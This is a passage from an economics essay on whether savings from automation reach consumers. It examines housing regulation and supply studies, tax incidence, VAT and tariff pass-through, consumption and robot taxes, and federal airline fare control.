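Since 1976, manufactured homes have had their own national building code, run by the Department of Housing and Urban Development. It overrides state and local building codes, so a factory can sell one design across the country. It does not override most zoning, and many towns keep these homes out or confine them to special parks. The code required a permanent chassis, the steel frame on which the home travels by road. The frame adds cost, raises the floor and makes a second storey difficult, and it helps opponents treat the home as a vehicle.

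James Schmitz, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argues that conventional builders sabotaged cheaper factory-built housing by using their influence over HUD and local governments to get subsidies for site-built houses, zoning against factory-built ones and a code that kept factories out of the main housing market. Conventional builders had a clear interest in such rules. But shipments of factory-built homes fell by more than half between 1973 and 1975, before the code took effect, during a recession and a wave of defaults on mobile-home loans. They recovered to about 370,000 in 1998 with the chassis rule in place, then collapsed after another round of bad lending. "Monopoly" is also an odd word for an industry of tiny firms, although such firms can lobby together.

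These objections weaken zoning less than the chassis rule as an explanation of why factory-built homes stayed rare in expensive suburbs. Credit seems to explain the booms and collapses.

The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law in July 2026 without President Trump's signature, removed the chassis requirement (Williams, *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act becomes law*, 2026). It also exempts some housing projects from federal environmental review (Ripon Advance, *Hill's bipartisan, bicameral housing expansion package becomes law*, 2026). According to HUD's *Next Generation Manufactured Housing Action Plan*, the department still has to write standards for the structure, transport and foundations of homes without a chassis. HUD also wants a national code for factory-made buildings with five or more apartments, which would let a factory produce the same building for many states.

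Manufactured homes cost 35 to 73 percent as much as site-built houses, according to MATR's *New Federal Act Boosts Manufactured Housing Affordability Nationwide* (2026), though some of the difference probably reflects smaller and plainer homes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Housing Law Adds Chassis-Free Homes to Federal Definition* (2026) reported in late October that most states have a year to certify that they comply with the new definition, which includes homes built without a chassis, but that local zoning can still keep these homes out.

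AI might speed up permits as well as construction. After the fires of January 2025, California arranged for Los Angeles to use software that checks building plans against local codes before an official sees them. This can save weeks of corrections, but it doesn't increase the number of homes that zoning allows, and large projects can spend years in consultation with neighbours before anyone checks the detailed plans. AI can also slow down consultation. A British service called Objector searches planning applications for grounds to oppose them and drafts the objection letters, so residents can object without knowing planning law.

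### Do building rules explain differences between cities?

Economists generally agree that more homes lead to lower prices, but they disagree about whether strict building rules explain why some American cities have become so much more expensive than others.

In *America's Housing Supply Problem*, Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) defend the usual view that tight supply is largely to blame for high housing prices. They calculate that the United States would have 15 million more homes if the stock had grown as fast from 2000 to 2020 as it did in the previous two decades. The change is most striking in southern and western cities once known for cheap housing, such as Miami. Inflation-adjusted prices there rose 5 percent between 1975 and 1999, compared with 160 percent in San Francisco. From 2000 to 2024, Miami had the fastest price growth of the 20 areas in a leading index. The share of Miami's new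 homes built in its more expensive, low-density neighbourhoods also fell, from 44 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s.

Stronger demand should bring higher prices and more building, so higher prices with less building suggest that supply has tightened. This pattern was strongest where land-use rules are strict. Glaeser and Gyourko consider regulation the most natural explanation but present no further evidence that it was the cause. The building industry also lost over half its firms and employees between 2004 and 2022. Glaeser and Gyourko accept a point by Raven Molloy of the Federal Reserve that rents have often risen less than house prices in the most expensive markets, so tenants have suffered less than house prices suggest.

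Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, tested the usual view across American metropolitan areas. In the example of the two cities, the amount of housing rises three times as fast as the price in the flexible city and a quarter as fast in the restrictive one. If some real cities are much stricter than others, their housing and prices should show a similar contrast. The researchers used four standard measures of how tight supply is: two estimates of supply elasticity, a survey of local regulation, and land's share of home values. From 2000 to 2020, income growth predicted the same rise in prices and in the number of homes whether a city scored as strict or not. The estimated supply elasticity was about 1 in both groups. The results were the same for rents and for data going back to 1980.

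San Francisco and Houston illustrate the result in Louie, Mondragon and Wieland's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Inflation-adjusted house prices rose by 2.4 percent a year in San Francisco and 1 percent in Houston, but income per person also grew faster in San Francisco, by 2.2 percent a year compared with 0.83 percent in Houston. Over twenty years, prices rose relative to income by about 4 percent in San Francisco and 3 percent in Houston. That is a small difference for two cities with supposedly opposite approaches to building.

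Michael Wiebe, quoted in Econlib's *Never reason from a population change*, objected that the test relies on total income, which includes population growth. Strict building rules keep newcomers out, so they reduce the growth in demand that the test takes as given. Scott Sumner compared the test's reasoning to saying that Europeans use less petrol because they drive small cars, when high petrol taxes are one reason their cars are small.

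The reply to this objection is convincing. A city with strict building rules may well attract fewer people, but each extra home there should still come with a larger rise in price than elsewhere, and in the data it did not. Repeating the test with income per person, leaving out population, gave the same result. The test would go wrong if building tended to become easier in strict cities just when their incomes were growing, but it is hard to think of a reason why it would.

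Salim Furth raised a harder problem: among cities with the same income growth, prices rose somewhat faster in those with strict building rules. In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) reply that if tight supply were the reason, the number of homes should have grown correspondingly more slowly in those cities, and it did not. They suggest that buyers were probably paying more for pleasant locations. This explanation is plausible, but the test does not prove it.

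Housing analyst Kevin Erdmann accepts the finding but draws the opposite lesson, arguing in *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed* that supply has become similarly tight everywhere. He says nearly all cities restrict apartments, and until 2008 cities such as Phoenix made up for this by building cheap houses on their outskirts. Then lenders stopped giving mortgages to many of the people who would have bought them. This could explain why elasticities were similar after 2008, but not why Louie and colleagues found the same pattern between 1980 and 2000, when, by his own account, coastal cities already had much tighter supply than the rest.

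His complaint about averages is stronger. If scarcity adds $100,000 to every plot, a $100,000 home doubles in price, while a $1 million home rises by only 10 percent. Poorer families pay more or leave. When they leave, the average income of the remaining residents rises, so the city can look no less affordable on average even though some people can no longer afford to live there.

The strictness measures themselves may be poor. Louie and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that no city has a single supply elasticity. If everyone in a city wins the lottery and nobody moves in or out, they bid for better homes, so prices rise and the number of homes stays the same. If poor migrants arrive instead, builders add cheap flats and prices hardly change. Housing supply in the same city, under the same rules, can therefore look completely inflexible or very flexible. Part of the contrast between San Francisco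 and Houston may come from the high pay of San Francisco's software engineers.

The test weakens the claim that strict rules explain which cities became expensive. It provides much less evidence about rules that are common to nearly all cities, or about particular neighbourhoods, where Louie and colleagues agree that regulation probably affects prices. It also concerns rising demand rather than cheaper construction methods, which they expect would still lower prices. However, their estimates suggest that automation would do little to make housing affordable by raising incomes. House prices rose slightly more than one for one with income per person, in cities with lax rules as well as strict ones.

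### What happened after reforms

In 2016, Auckland, New Zealand, let owners build more homes on about three quarters of its residential land, a change known as upzoning. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared permits in the upzoned areas with permits in areas where the rules stayed the same. In 2023 they estimated that the reform had led to permits for about 21,800 extra homes in five years, equal to roughly 4 percent of the city's homes.

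This comparison can exaggerate the effect. If a developer moves a project from an unchanged street to an upzoned one, permits shift from one group to the other but the city gains no homes. Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips therefore calculated how fast permits would have had to grow without the reform for it to have had no effect, and judged such growth implausible. Cameron Murray and Tim Helm disagreed. They argued that permits were already rising before 2016 and that a continuing boom could explain the increase.

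A separate study by Greenaway-McGrevy compared Auckland's rents with a weighted average of rents in other New Zealand towns, chosen to match Auckland's path before the reform. Six years after the reform, rents for three-bedroom homes in Auckland were 26 to 33 percent lower than that average implied. The extra homes alone are unlikely to explain this difference. Erdmann's *Cool Paper on the progressive effect of upzoning* gives the usual rule of thumb that 1 percent more homes lower rents by about 2 percent, so 4 percent more homes would lower them by about 8 percent. Even if the number of extra homes had doubled by the sixth year, much of the difference would remain unexplained. The remainder may reflect unusually fast rent growth in the other towns.

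American cities offer evidence on a smaller scale. Comparing places with and without new buildings is misleading because developers build where they expect demand to grow, as The Argument's *The anti-market delusion at the heart of the housing crisis* points out. Better studies compare homes at slightly different distances from new buildings, or use differences in when construction happened. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed found that large new apartment buildings in low-income areas lowered nearby rents by about 6 percent, compared with rents slightly farther away or near sites where construction came later. Xiaodi Li found that in New York a 10 percent increase in the number of homes within 500 feet lowered rents there by 1 percent. A study that Erdmann describes found a larger effect. About 30 percent more floor space lowered rents within 500 feet by roughly 10 percent over ten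 years.

These studies answer the worry that an upmarket new building will attract richer residents and raise nearby rents. They don't measure most of the benefit to the rest of the city, because people who move into a new building vacate homes elsewhere. According to CfOC's *Details on Why Supply Matters* (2026), a research review by Been, Ellen and O'Regan concludes that new supply generally lowers rents, or slows their growth, across a region.

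Austin is the most popular American example. The Argument reports that the city's housing stock grew by 30 percent between 2015 and 2024 and that rents fell between 2021 and 2026, by even more after inflation. Austin abolished parking requirements and allowed three homes on a single-house plot only in late 2023, so most of the new homes were built under the earlier rules, and the city is weak evidence about the effect of those reforms. Demand also cooled after the pandemic boom, but Austin is still good evidence that a fast-growing city can build enough to bring rents down.

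Most reforms have a smaller effect. An earlier study by Christina Stacy and colleagues found that cities that loosened their rules had only 0.8 percent more homes three to nine years later. Tobias Peter and three co-authors disputed the study, and Stacy, Freemark and Lo (2026) defended their results in *Reply to "A Critique of an Urban Studies Article"*. The dispute is partly about what counts as a reform. A city that allows taller buildings but keeps its parking rules and height fees may not have made any new projects worth building.

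Even successful reforms take time. In one simulation, the housing stock grows by 1.5 percent a year, and a typical one-bedroom flat still takes decades to become affordable for a full-time worker without a degree. The study attributes this to inequality and recommends subsidies. The Better Cities Project, which favours looser rules, disputes the study in *Inequality matters in housing—but supply still sets the price*, arguing that the result should be compared with what happens if the city doesn't build. If 1.5 percent more homes a year were built beyond what a growing population needed, the stock would be 16 percent larger after ten years. Rents would be 14 to 26 percent lower than otherwise, assuming that each extra 1 percent of homes lowers them by 1 to 2 percent. Tenants would notice the difference, though subsidies could reach the poorest sooner.

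States have recently taken more housing decisions away from cities. In 2025, California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from its environmental review law and allowed taller apartment buildings near major public transport stops. Texas stopped its large cities from requiring big plots in new subdivisions and let developers put apartments in commercial areas. These laws are too new to have had a measurable effect on rents. They may provide a better test of the dispute over supply than another ranking of cities would, because they change the rules for many cities at once.

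### What the rules protect, and who pays

Some building rules save lives. Apartment blocks need fire-resistant walls and stairs that everyone can use to escape, which is one reason HUD cannot simply extend its code for single homes to larger buildings. Other rules keep homes off flood plains and away from noisy factories. Leaving safety to the market would be a poor way to save money, because a buyer can't easily inspect the wiring behind a wall.

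Density limits protect things such as sunlight, parking, quiet streets and places at the local school. These matter to residents, many of whom have most of their savings in their homes. But the people who would have lived in the flats that these limits block mostly live elsewhere and cannot vote against the limits. A council that hears only from residents will therefore tend to restrict building too much, even if every objection it hears is sincere. Charging developers for the roads and schools that new residents need would deal with some of these objections without capping the number of homes.

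Rent control leaves the shortage in place and changes which tenants bear it. In 1994 San Francisco extended it to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared these buildings with similar ones built just after the cutoff. Tenants in the controlled buildings were 10 to 20 percent more likely to stay at their address, which benefits people with jobs and friends nearby. But landlords cut the supply of rental housing in those buildings by 15 percent, for instance by converting flats for sale, and Diamond and her colleagues estimate that this raised rents across the city by about 5 percent. Later arrivals paid for much of what sitting tenants gained. Many cities exempt new buildings, which reduces the harm to construction if developers believe the exemption will last.

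## Taxes and tariffs on goods that have become cheaper to make

Unlike building rules, which affect one large item in the household budget, taxes affect nearly everything a household buys. How much of a saving they cancel depends partly on whether the government charges a percentage of the price or a fixed amount. With a 20 percent sales tax, a shirt that sells for $50 before tax costs $60. If automation halves the pre-tax price, the buyer pays $30, also half as much. A percentage tax leaves the percentage saving intact unless the government raises the rate. But if the tax is a fixed $10 a shirt, the price falls from $60 to $35, or by 42 percent. Fixed taxes make up a larger share of the price as production gets cheaper. Governments often charge them on petrol, alcohol and tobacco, as they did on many goods in the nineteenth century.

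### Who pays a tax

The firm that hands a tax to the government may recover it from its customers by charging more. Tax incidence describes who ends up poorer. Suppose the government puts a $3 tax on a product that sells for $20 in a competitive market. Buyers want 1 percent less for each 1 percent rise in the price they pay, and sellers offer 2 percent less for each 1 percent fall in what they receive. The market settles where both sides cut back equally. That happens when buyers pay $2 more (a 10 percent rise, so they buy 10 percent less) and sellers receive $1 less (a 5 percent fall, so they supply 10 percent less). In general:

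buyers' share of the tax = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Both elasticities count as positive numbers, so here the buyers' share is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two thirds. The side that can more easily do without the trade pays a smaller share of the tax.

Buyers pay all of a tax on a product if any number of factories can make it at the same cost, because supply elasticity is then practically infinite. If supply is fixed, as with land, the owners pay the tax instead. In the long run, buyers should pay nearly all of the tax on many automated goods, because factories and software are easy to copy. Sellers bear more of it before factories have had time to close or expand.

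The formula assumes competition. The monopolist with a straight-line demand curve, which passed on half of a cost saving, would also pass on half of a per-unit tax, because such a tax affects its pricing in the same way as a production cost. Evidence on how taxes change prices is therefore also evidence of how much of a cost saving reaches buyers.

### When VAT goes up and comes down

In January 2007 Finland cut VAT on haircuts from 22 to 8 percent as an experiment, and in January 2012 it put the rate back. In *What Goes Up May Not Come Down*, Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues compared hairdressers with beauty salons, whose VAT did not change. Prices responded twice as strongly to the increase as to the cut. Hairdressers' prices, profits and markups stayed higher after the tax returned to its old level.

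For example, a hypothetical salon charges €122, including €22 in tax. If it passed on all of a tax cut, its price would fall to €108, but it passes on half and charges €115. When the tax returns to its original rate, the salon passes on the whole increase and charges €130. Customers then pay €8 more than they did before the cut, at the same tax rate.

The researchers found a similar pattern in all the VAT changes that European Union members made between 1996 and 2015. In a summary on Microeconomic Insights, a site where economists explain their research, they warn that forecasters who ignore the difference would overestimate the effect of a VAT cut on prices about threefold. Standard theory does not explain why the difference lasts. Because changing prices costs money, a firm may leave its price alone during inflation and wait for other prices to catch up, but the resulting difference should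 disappear within months. The researchers suspect that the cause is a norm of fairness, under which customers accept a higher price when costs rise but do not resent a firm that keeps its price when costs fall.

If they are right, the same norm could delay savings from automation. But in cement, industry-wide changes in cost reached prices in full over nearly 40 years, while Finland's hairdressers had the lower tax for only five. A firm that keeps a saving also gives its rivals a reason to expand. The Finnish evidence is more useful for judging how slowly buyers may receive a saving than whether they ever will.

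Cavallo, Kostyshyna and colleagues tracked daily prices at seven retailers after Canada put tariffs on American goods in 2025 (*The Price Impact of Canadian Retaliatory Tariffs*). Prices of the affected goods had gradually risen 6.3 percent by August, and they fell back much faster once Canada removed most of the tariffs on 1 September. Prices had risen more where shops labelled goods as "Tariffed". The labels may also explain the quick fall, since customers who know that a tariff raised the price will notice when the tariff ends.

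### American tariffs

In 2012 and 2016 the United States imposed antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports it considers unfairly cheap, on washing machines from South Korea and then China. Prices fell or barely changed, because manufacturers moved production to other countries. In 2018 it imposed tariffs on washers from nearly every country. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020) found in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* that washer prices then rose by nearly 12 percent. This fits the incidence formula, because demand for one country's washers is very elastic when buyers can easily switch to washers from another, but buyers have few ways to avoid a tariff on almost all imported washers.

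Dryer prices rose by as much as washer prices, although dryers faced no tariff. People often buy the two together, so sellers could spread the cost over both. American brands became more expensive too. Flaaen and colleagues counted all of these increases and found that consumer prices had risen more than in proportion to the tariff.

The 2025 tariffs covered nearly all products and trading partners. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026) report in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* that the average American tariff rose from about 3 percent at the start of the year to about 16 percent in September. They estimate that 26 percent of the increase reached consumer prices. Nearly two thirds of this effect came directly from imports. The rest came through American-made goods, whose makers paid more for imported parts and raised their markups when foreign competition weakened. These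 indirect effects took nine to twelve months to appear.

Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2026), in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, estimated a similar pass-through of 24 percent from the daily prices of about 359,000 products at five large retailers. Both figures understate how much of the tariff consumers paid, because the tariff applies to the import price, which is about half of the shop price. If a lamp costs $50 to import and sells for $100, a 20 percent tariff adds $10 to its cost. A shop that passes on all $10 raises its price by 10 percent, which is half the tariff rate and so counts as a pass-through of only 50 percent. Cavallo and colleagues calculate that consumers bore up to 43 percent of the burden and American firms the rest.

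By October 2025, imported goods in the data cost 6.2 percent more than earlier trends implied, and American-made goods cost 3.6 percent more. The tariffs had added about 0.76 percentage points to the consumer price index. Prices rose faster for cheaper varieties of a product than for expensive ones, probably because their sellers had thinner margins. Low-income households therefore likely faced larger price increases.

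Tariffs seem to have cancelled a fall in goods prices. Almazora (2026), in *Tariffs added 2.9 percentage points to goods inflation, New York Fed finds*, reports that goods prices would have dipped without the tariffs. The estimate comes from *How Fast Do Tariffs Pass Through into Consumer Prices?*, an October 2026 post by Amiti, Heise and Weinstein. Automation would not necessarily have caused the dip, since weak demand and shops clearing old models can also lower prices.

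The largest of these tariffs are no longer in force. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law President Trump had used to impose them does not authorise tariffs. He replaced them with a 10 percent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for 150 days. In May the Court of International Trade ruled that this tariff was also unlawful, but its order covered only the parties to the case, and the administration has appealed. The tariff expired on 24 July. The administration has also turned to Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices and has no 150-day limit. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that in July the administration announced a 25 percent tariff on some Brazilian goods under Section 301.

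Importers are now seeking tariff refunds. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a November motion to return $166 billion from the emergency tariffs to all eligible importers. *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* (James, 2026) covers a suit filed on 2 December over the more than $31 billion that the government still holds from the 10 percent tariff. Shoppers have no claim to either sum. A refund for last year's shipments doesn't reduce the cost of the next one, so it gives importers little reason to lower their prices.

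### How many years of progress a tax cancels

Döpper and colleagues estimate that production costs for packaged goods fell by about 2.1 percent a year after inflation between 2006 and 2019. The table shows how long costs would have to fall at that rate to bring prices back down if buyers received the whole saving.

| Tariff | Rise in price | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 tariff, washing machines | 12% | 5.3 years |
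| 2025 tariffs, imported goods | 6.2% | 2.8 years |
| 2025 tariffs, American-made goods | 3.6% | 1.7 years |

The comparison is rough, because washing machines are not packaged goods and progress varies widely by product. Television prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 13 percent a year since 1997. At that pace, the decline would offset a 12 percent increase in about ten months.

A tariff raises the price once, while costs can fall every year. To cancel a yearly fall of 2.1 percent, the government would have to raise the tax gradually to 24 percent after a decade and 53 percent after two. So an unchanged tax delays the benefit of automation by a few years but does not stop it, unless it also slows progress, for instance by protecting firms that would otherwise have to modernise.

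### Moving taxes from pay to spending

AI may give governments a reason to raise taxes on spending much further. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood put labour's share of American federal tax revenue at about three quarters. If machines take over more of the work, this revenue shrinks relative to the economy, just when displaced workers need support. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* includes a formula for the most that taxes on pay can raise:

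maximum revenue as a share of output = L ÷ (1 + e × L)

L is labour's share of income, and e is the percentage by which people work more when their after-tax pay rises by 1 percent. With e at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25 percent of output. If labour's share of output fell to 30 percent, taxes on pay alone would have to be set at about 83 percent to raise that much. If it fell to 10 percent, even a rate of 100 percent would not raise enough.

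Revenue could still grow in dollars if AI made the economy much larger. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments could then, in principle, keep taxing pay. But he agrees with Korinek and Lockwood that taxes on spending will probably grow, because they are a way to share the gains that go to owners of capital.

For a worker, a tax on wages and a tax on spending are nearly equivalent. Suppose someone earns $100 and spends it all. A 25 percent tax on wages leaves $75, which buys $75 worth of goods. Under a 33.3 percent tax on spending, the worker keeps the whole $100 but pays $25 in tax when buying the same $75 worth of goods. In general, a tax on spending at rate c takes as much purchasing power as a wage tax of c ÷ (1 + c). This is also true for someone who saves. If savings double before retirement, the $75 left after the wage tax grows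 to $150. Under the spending tax, $100 grows to $200, which buys $150 worth of goods after $50 in tax.

Under the tax on spending, shop prices rise by a third, but so does take-home pay, so workers can buy as much as before. Comparing shop prices with pay before tax would make life look more expensive and could hide a large saving from automation. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes with a single tax on consumption would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. If production costs then fell by 2.1 percent a year, shop prices would take 15 years to return to their old level, even though workers would receive the saving throughout. If a 33.3 percent tax on spending were added to existing taxes instead of replacing them, a worker who took home $75 could buy only $56 worth of goods.

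### Savers, pensioners and cash payments

The equivalence fails for people who already have savings. A retiree with $200,000 saved from wages taxed long ago could buy $200,000 worth of goods before the change but only $150,000 worth after it. The effect is the same as a one-time 25 percent tax on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that people would see an explicit tax of this kind as expropriation. An unexpected tax on spending takes just as much, though fewer people might recognise it as a tax on wealth.

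People on fixed incomes lose too. A private pension that pays the same dollar amount every month would buy a quarter less. American Social Security benefits rise with consumer prices, so recipients would mostly keep their purchasing power, though with a delay. A welfare payment that rises only when legislators vote for it could lag behind prices for years.

A cash payment to everyone changes which households end up worse off. The table compares three households that spend all the money shown, assuming investment income was untaxed before the change.

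| Household | Goods bought with a 25% wage tax | With a 33.3% spending tax | With an $8,000 payment as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker earning $60,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $51,000 |
| Retiree drawing $20,000 a year from savings | $20,000 | $15,000 | $21,000 |
| Investor drawing $300,000 a year | $300,000 | $225,000 | $231,000 |

The payment more than covers the retiree's loss, and it would fully compensate anyone who had been living on less than $24,000 a year from savings. Nearly all the money comes from the investor, who used to pay no tax. A country with few such investors could afford only a smaller payment. William Gale told the GovAI seminar that he had found in earlier research that a VAT combined with a basic income can be more progressive than the income tax.

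A tax on spending raises less when workers lose their jobs, because they buy less. Some critics conclude that it will fail for the same reason as a tax on pay, but the income those workers lose mostly goes to other people, who spend part of it. Suppose workers receive 60 of every 100 in income and spend all of it, while owners receive 40 and spend half. Total spending is 80. If automation cuts the workers' share to 20 and raises the owners' to 80, spending falls to 60 and the tax raises a quarter less. The economy would have to grow by a third to restore the revenue. Cash payments to displaced workers do not solve the problem by themselves, because the government gets back only a quarter of what it pays out. The size of the loss depends on how much the owners spend and how fast the economy grows.

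Gale also pointed out that someone who saves money to found a dynasty, instead of spending it, never pays a tax on spending. Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI systems that own most of the economy's capital and reinvest what it earns. A tax on human spending would miss most of that income, so in that case they would tax the capital, at around 4 percent a year in their simplest model. The rate depends on how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later. Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much if people no longer controlled the AI. If people still controlled it, he thinks a tax on its owners would be justified even if it slowed growth somewhat, because it would help people accept the economic system as legitimate.

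High taxes on spending also push people towards untaxed alternatives. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, the tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but doesn't apply to the time people spend washing up by hand. The same would be true of a cleaning robot. People might also buy more goods on the black market. Governments could respond by taxing different goods at different rates, though that would make the tax system more complicated.

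### Robots, computing power and tokens

Some proposals would tax AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between the AI services that households buy and the machines, computing power and tokens that businesses use. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription works like any other sales tax. A 20 percent tax would raise the price of a $20 monthly subscription to $24 without changing the price of bread. A tax on the tokens that a bakery's suppliers use would raise the cost of making bread, and each firm in the supply chain might add its usual markup to the tax.

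Taxes on business use can also stop firms from choosing the cheapest method. Suppose a task costs $10 when a person does it and $8 when AI does it. A tax of $3 on each task done by AI raises the cost of using AI to $11, so the firm keeps the person. The government collects nothing, buyers save nothing, and each task uses $2 more in resources than it would with AI. If AI could do the task for $2, the firm would switch and pay $5 per task, including the tax. Buyers in a competitive market would then receive $5 of the $8 saving and the government $3. With a tax on the final product instead, the firm would use AI in both cases.

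Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and want businesses exempt from taxes on AI tokens. VAT already works this way, because businesses reclaim the tax they pay on their purchases. It would still be awkward to separate business from personal use for a freelance designer who uses one subscription for both work and holiday plans. Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would benefit from the exemption. However, the company had no part in the analysis, and the argument for exempting business inputs is decades older than modern AI.

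Gale raised a more practical objection when the seminar turned to Bill Gates's proposed robot tax. He said he did not understand what a robot was. If it is any labour-saving technology, he argued, then a washing machine, a PC and Microsoft Windows are all robots. He also thought it counterproductive to tax machines that the government subsidises through its support for investment.

Other economists have made a theoretical case for a robot tax. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles studied workers in disappearing routine jobs who are too far into their careers to change occupation. An income tax cannot single them out, because other people earn the same amount. A robot tax slows the fall in these workers' pay, which can justify some loss of output. In their model, the best policy is to tax robots only until these workers retire. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade,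 and Luddism*, also found a reason to tax robots, but put the best rate at only 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value and noted that this rate may fall as automation spreads.

Korinek and Lockwood mention a similar argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that such a tax could steer inventors towards technology that makes workers more productive. That argument no longer holds once human labour has lost most of its value. Gale's question about what counts as a robot is not resolved by any of these arguments. But if robots make up a tenth of a product's costs, a tax of 3.7 percent on them raises those costs by less than 0.4 percent, so a robot tax of the size that this theory supports would barely affect prices. The greater risk is that the tax would be set much higher.

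OpenAI's April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggests raising taxes on corporate income, the capital gains of the richest and lasting profits from AI, and exploring "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These taxes would affect prices differently. A tax on profits above the return investors need falls mainly on the owners, because a firm that already charges its most profitable price gains nothing by raising it, but a tax on automated labour would raise production costs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, notes that the paper gives no rate for corporate tax, and quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who dismissed it as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Without rates or definitions, nobody can estimate how the proposals would affect prices.

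### What the revenue buys

A tax can cancel a fall in prices without cancelling the gain to households. Suppose automation lowers the cost of a family's yearly purchases from $40,000 to $32,000, and a new 25 percent sales tax adds $8,000, bringing the total back to $40,000. If the government spends that $8,000 on health insurance that the family used to buy separately for the same amount, the family is as well off as it would have been without the tax. If the family values what it receives at only $4,000, it has lost half of the saving. VAT raises more revenue than any other tax in the mostly rich OECD countries, so a large part of what it adds to prices there returns to households as pensions, schools and hospitals.

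Tariffs raise less revenue for each dollar that shoppers pay. The government received nothing from the 12 percent increase in the price of untaxed dryers in 2018, or from the higher markups on American goods in 2025. Even so, tariff revenue peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025, which could have funded substantial public spending. Supporters of tariffs also want to bring back factories or change how other countries trade, and those aims may justify some of the cost to shoppers.

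All these taxes cause a loss that revenue figures leave out, because people give up purchases they would otherwise have made. Korinek and Lockwood note that this loss tends to grow with the square of the tax rate, so tripling a tax makes the loss about nine times as large. A low tax on nearly everything therefore usually wastes less than a high tax on a few goods that raises the same revenue.

Economists disagree about how to return the money to people whose work has lost its value. Gale would add a basic income to existing benefits, and reads the studies as showing that recipients work only slightly less. Weinzierl doubts that a basic income would help societies adjust well to mass displacement, and suggests subsidising work, including meaningful work that is now unpaid. Payments tied to work would not help a retiree whose savings buy a quarter less than before, so that approach would need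 a separate benefit for the old.

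## Price and entry controls after costs fell

A government can keep a price up without collecting a tax. A price floor stops sellers from charging less than a set amount, a production quota limits how much they may produce, and an entry control limits who may sell at all. Each can hold a price at its old level after production gets cheaper, but who gets the saving depends on the control.

In the market from the earlier examples, demand is p = 100 − q and competing sellers can make each unit for 40, so they sell 60 units at a price of 40. Automation then halves the unit cost to 20.

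| Rule | Price | Units sold | Who gets the saving of 20 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | Buyers |
| Price floor of 40 | 40 | 60 | Sellers, unless they spend it on winning customers |
| Quota of 60 units | 40 | 60 | Owners of the quota |
| 60 licences, each for one unit | 40 | 60 | Owners of the licences |

Under any of these rules, buyers pay 1,200 more for their 60 units than they would without the rule. The rule also prevents 20 sales to people who would have paid between 20 and 40. Those people lose 200 in total, which nobody receives.

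With a price floor, sellers earn 20 on each unit and want to sell far more than 60. They may spend that margin competing for each other's customers, or persuade the government to buy what customers won't. A quota becomes more restrictive as people get richer. If demand grows to p = 120 − q, a quota of 60 units raises the price to 60, while under the floor the price stays at 40 and sales grow to 80. Limiting the number of sellers works like a quota only if each seller has little room to expand, like a taxi driver with one car. Otherwise the price depends on how hard the remaining sellers compete.

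### Airlines under federal fare control

From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. According to *Airline Deregulation* (2006) by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the number of main carriers fell from 16 to 10 by 1974, despite 79 applications from new airlines. In 1966, World Airways asked to fly from coast to coast for $79. Levine, who worked at the board as an attorney around that time, recalls in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that the board gave the application low priority and then dismissed it because three years had passed without a hearing. Robson, who once chaired the board, cites a case in *Airline Deregulation* in which the board took eight years to let Continental fly between San Diego and Denver.

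Jets carried more people than propeller planes and made more trips a day, so each passenger-mile became cheaper to provide. Levine estimated that without regulation, a long flight could sell for 2.5 to 3.5 cents a mile, while the coast-to-coast fare of $178 came to about 7 cents a mile.

Flights that stayed within one state escaped the board's control, and California and Texas let airlines compete much more freely. According to *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014), a jet flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost $13.50 in 1965. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington, only 59 miles farther apart, was $24.65. By 1976 the California trip cost $22.50, while the federal fare for the same flight was $44. Southwest charged $25 from Dallas to San Antonio, or $15 at night and at weekends, while the federal fare was $37.

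California's busy routes might have been unusually cheap to serve, so the economist Theodore Keeler built a model of what flights cost. Its predictions were within about 3 percent of actual fares on the unregulated routes. By its estimates, the board's fares in 1968 were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above competitive costs, with the largest gaps on long routes. GAO checked his methods in 1977 and found them generally valid. William Jordan had earlier estimated that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without regulation, according to Reason's *Trends* (1973). That means regulated fares were about 47 to 89 percent too high, which is within Keeler's range.

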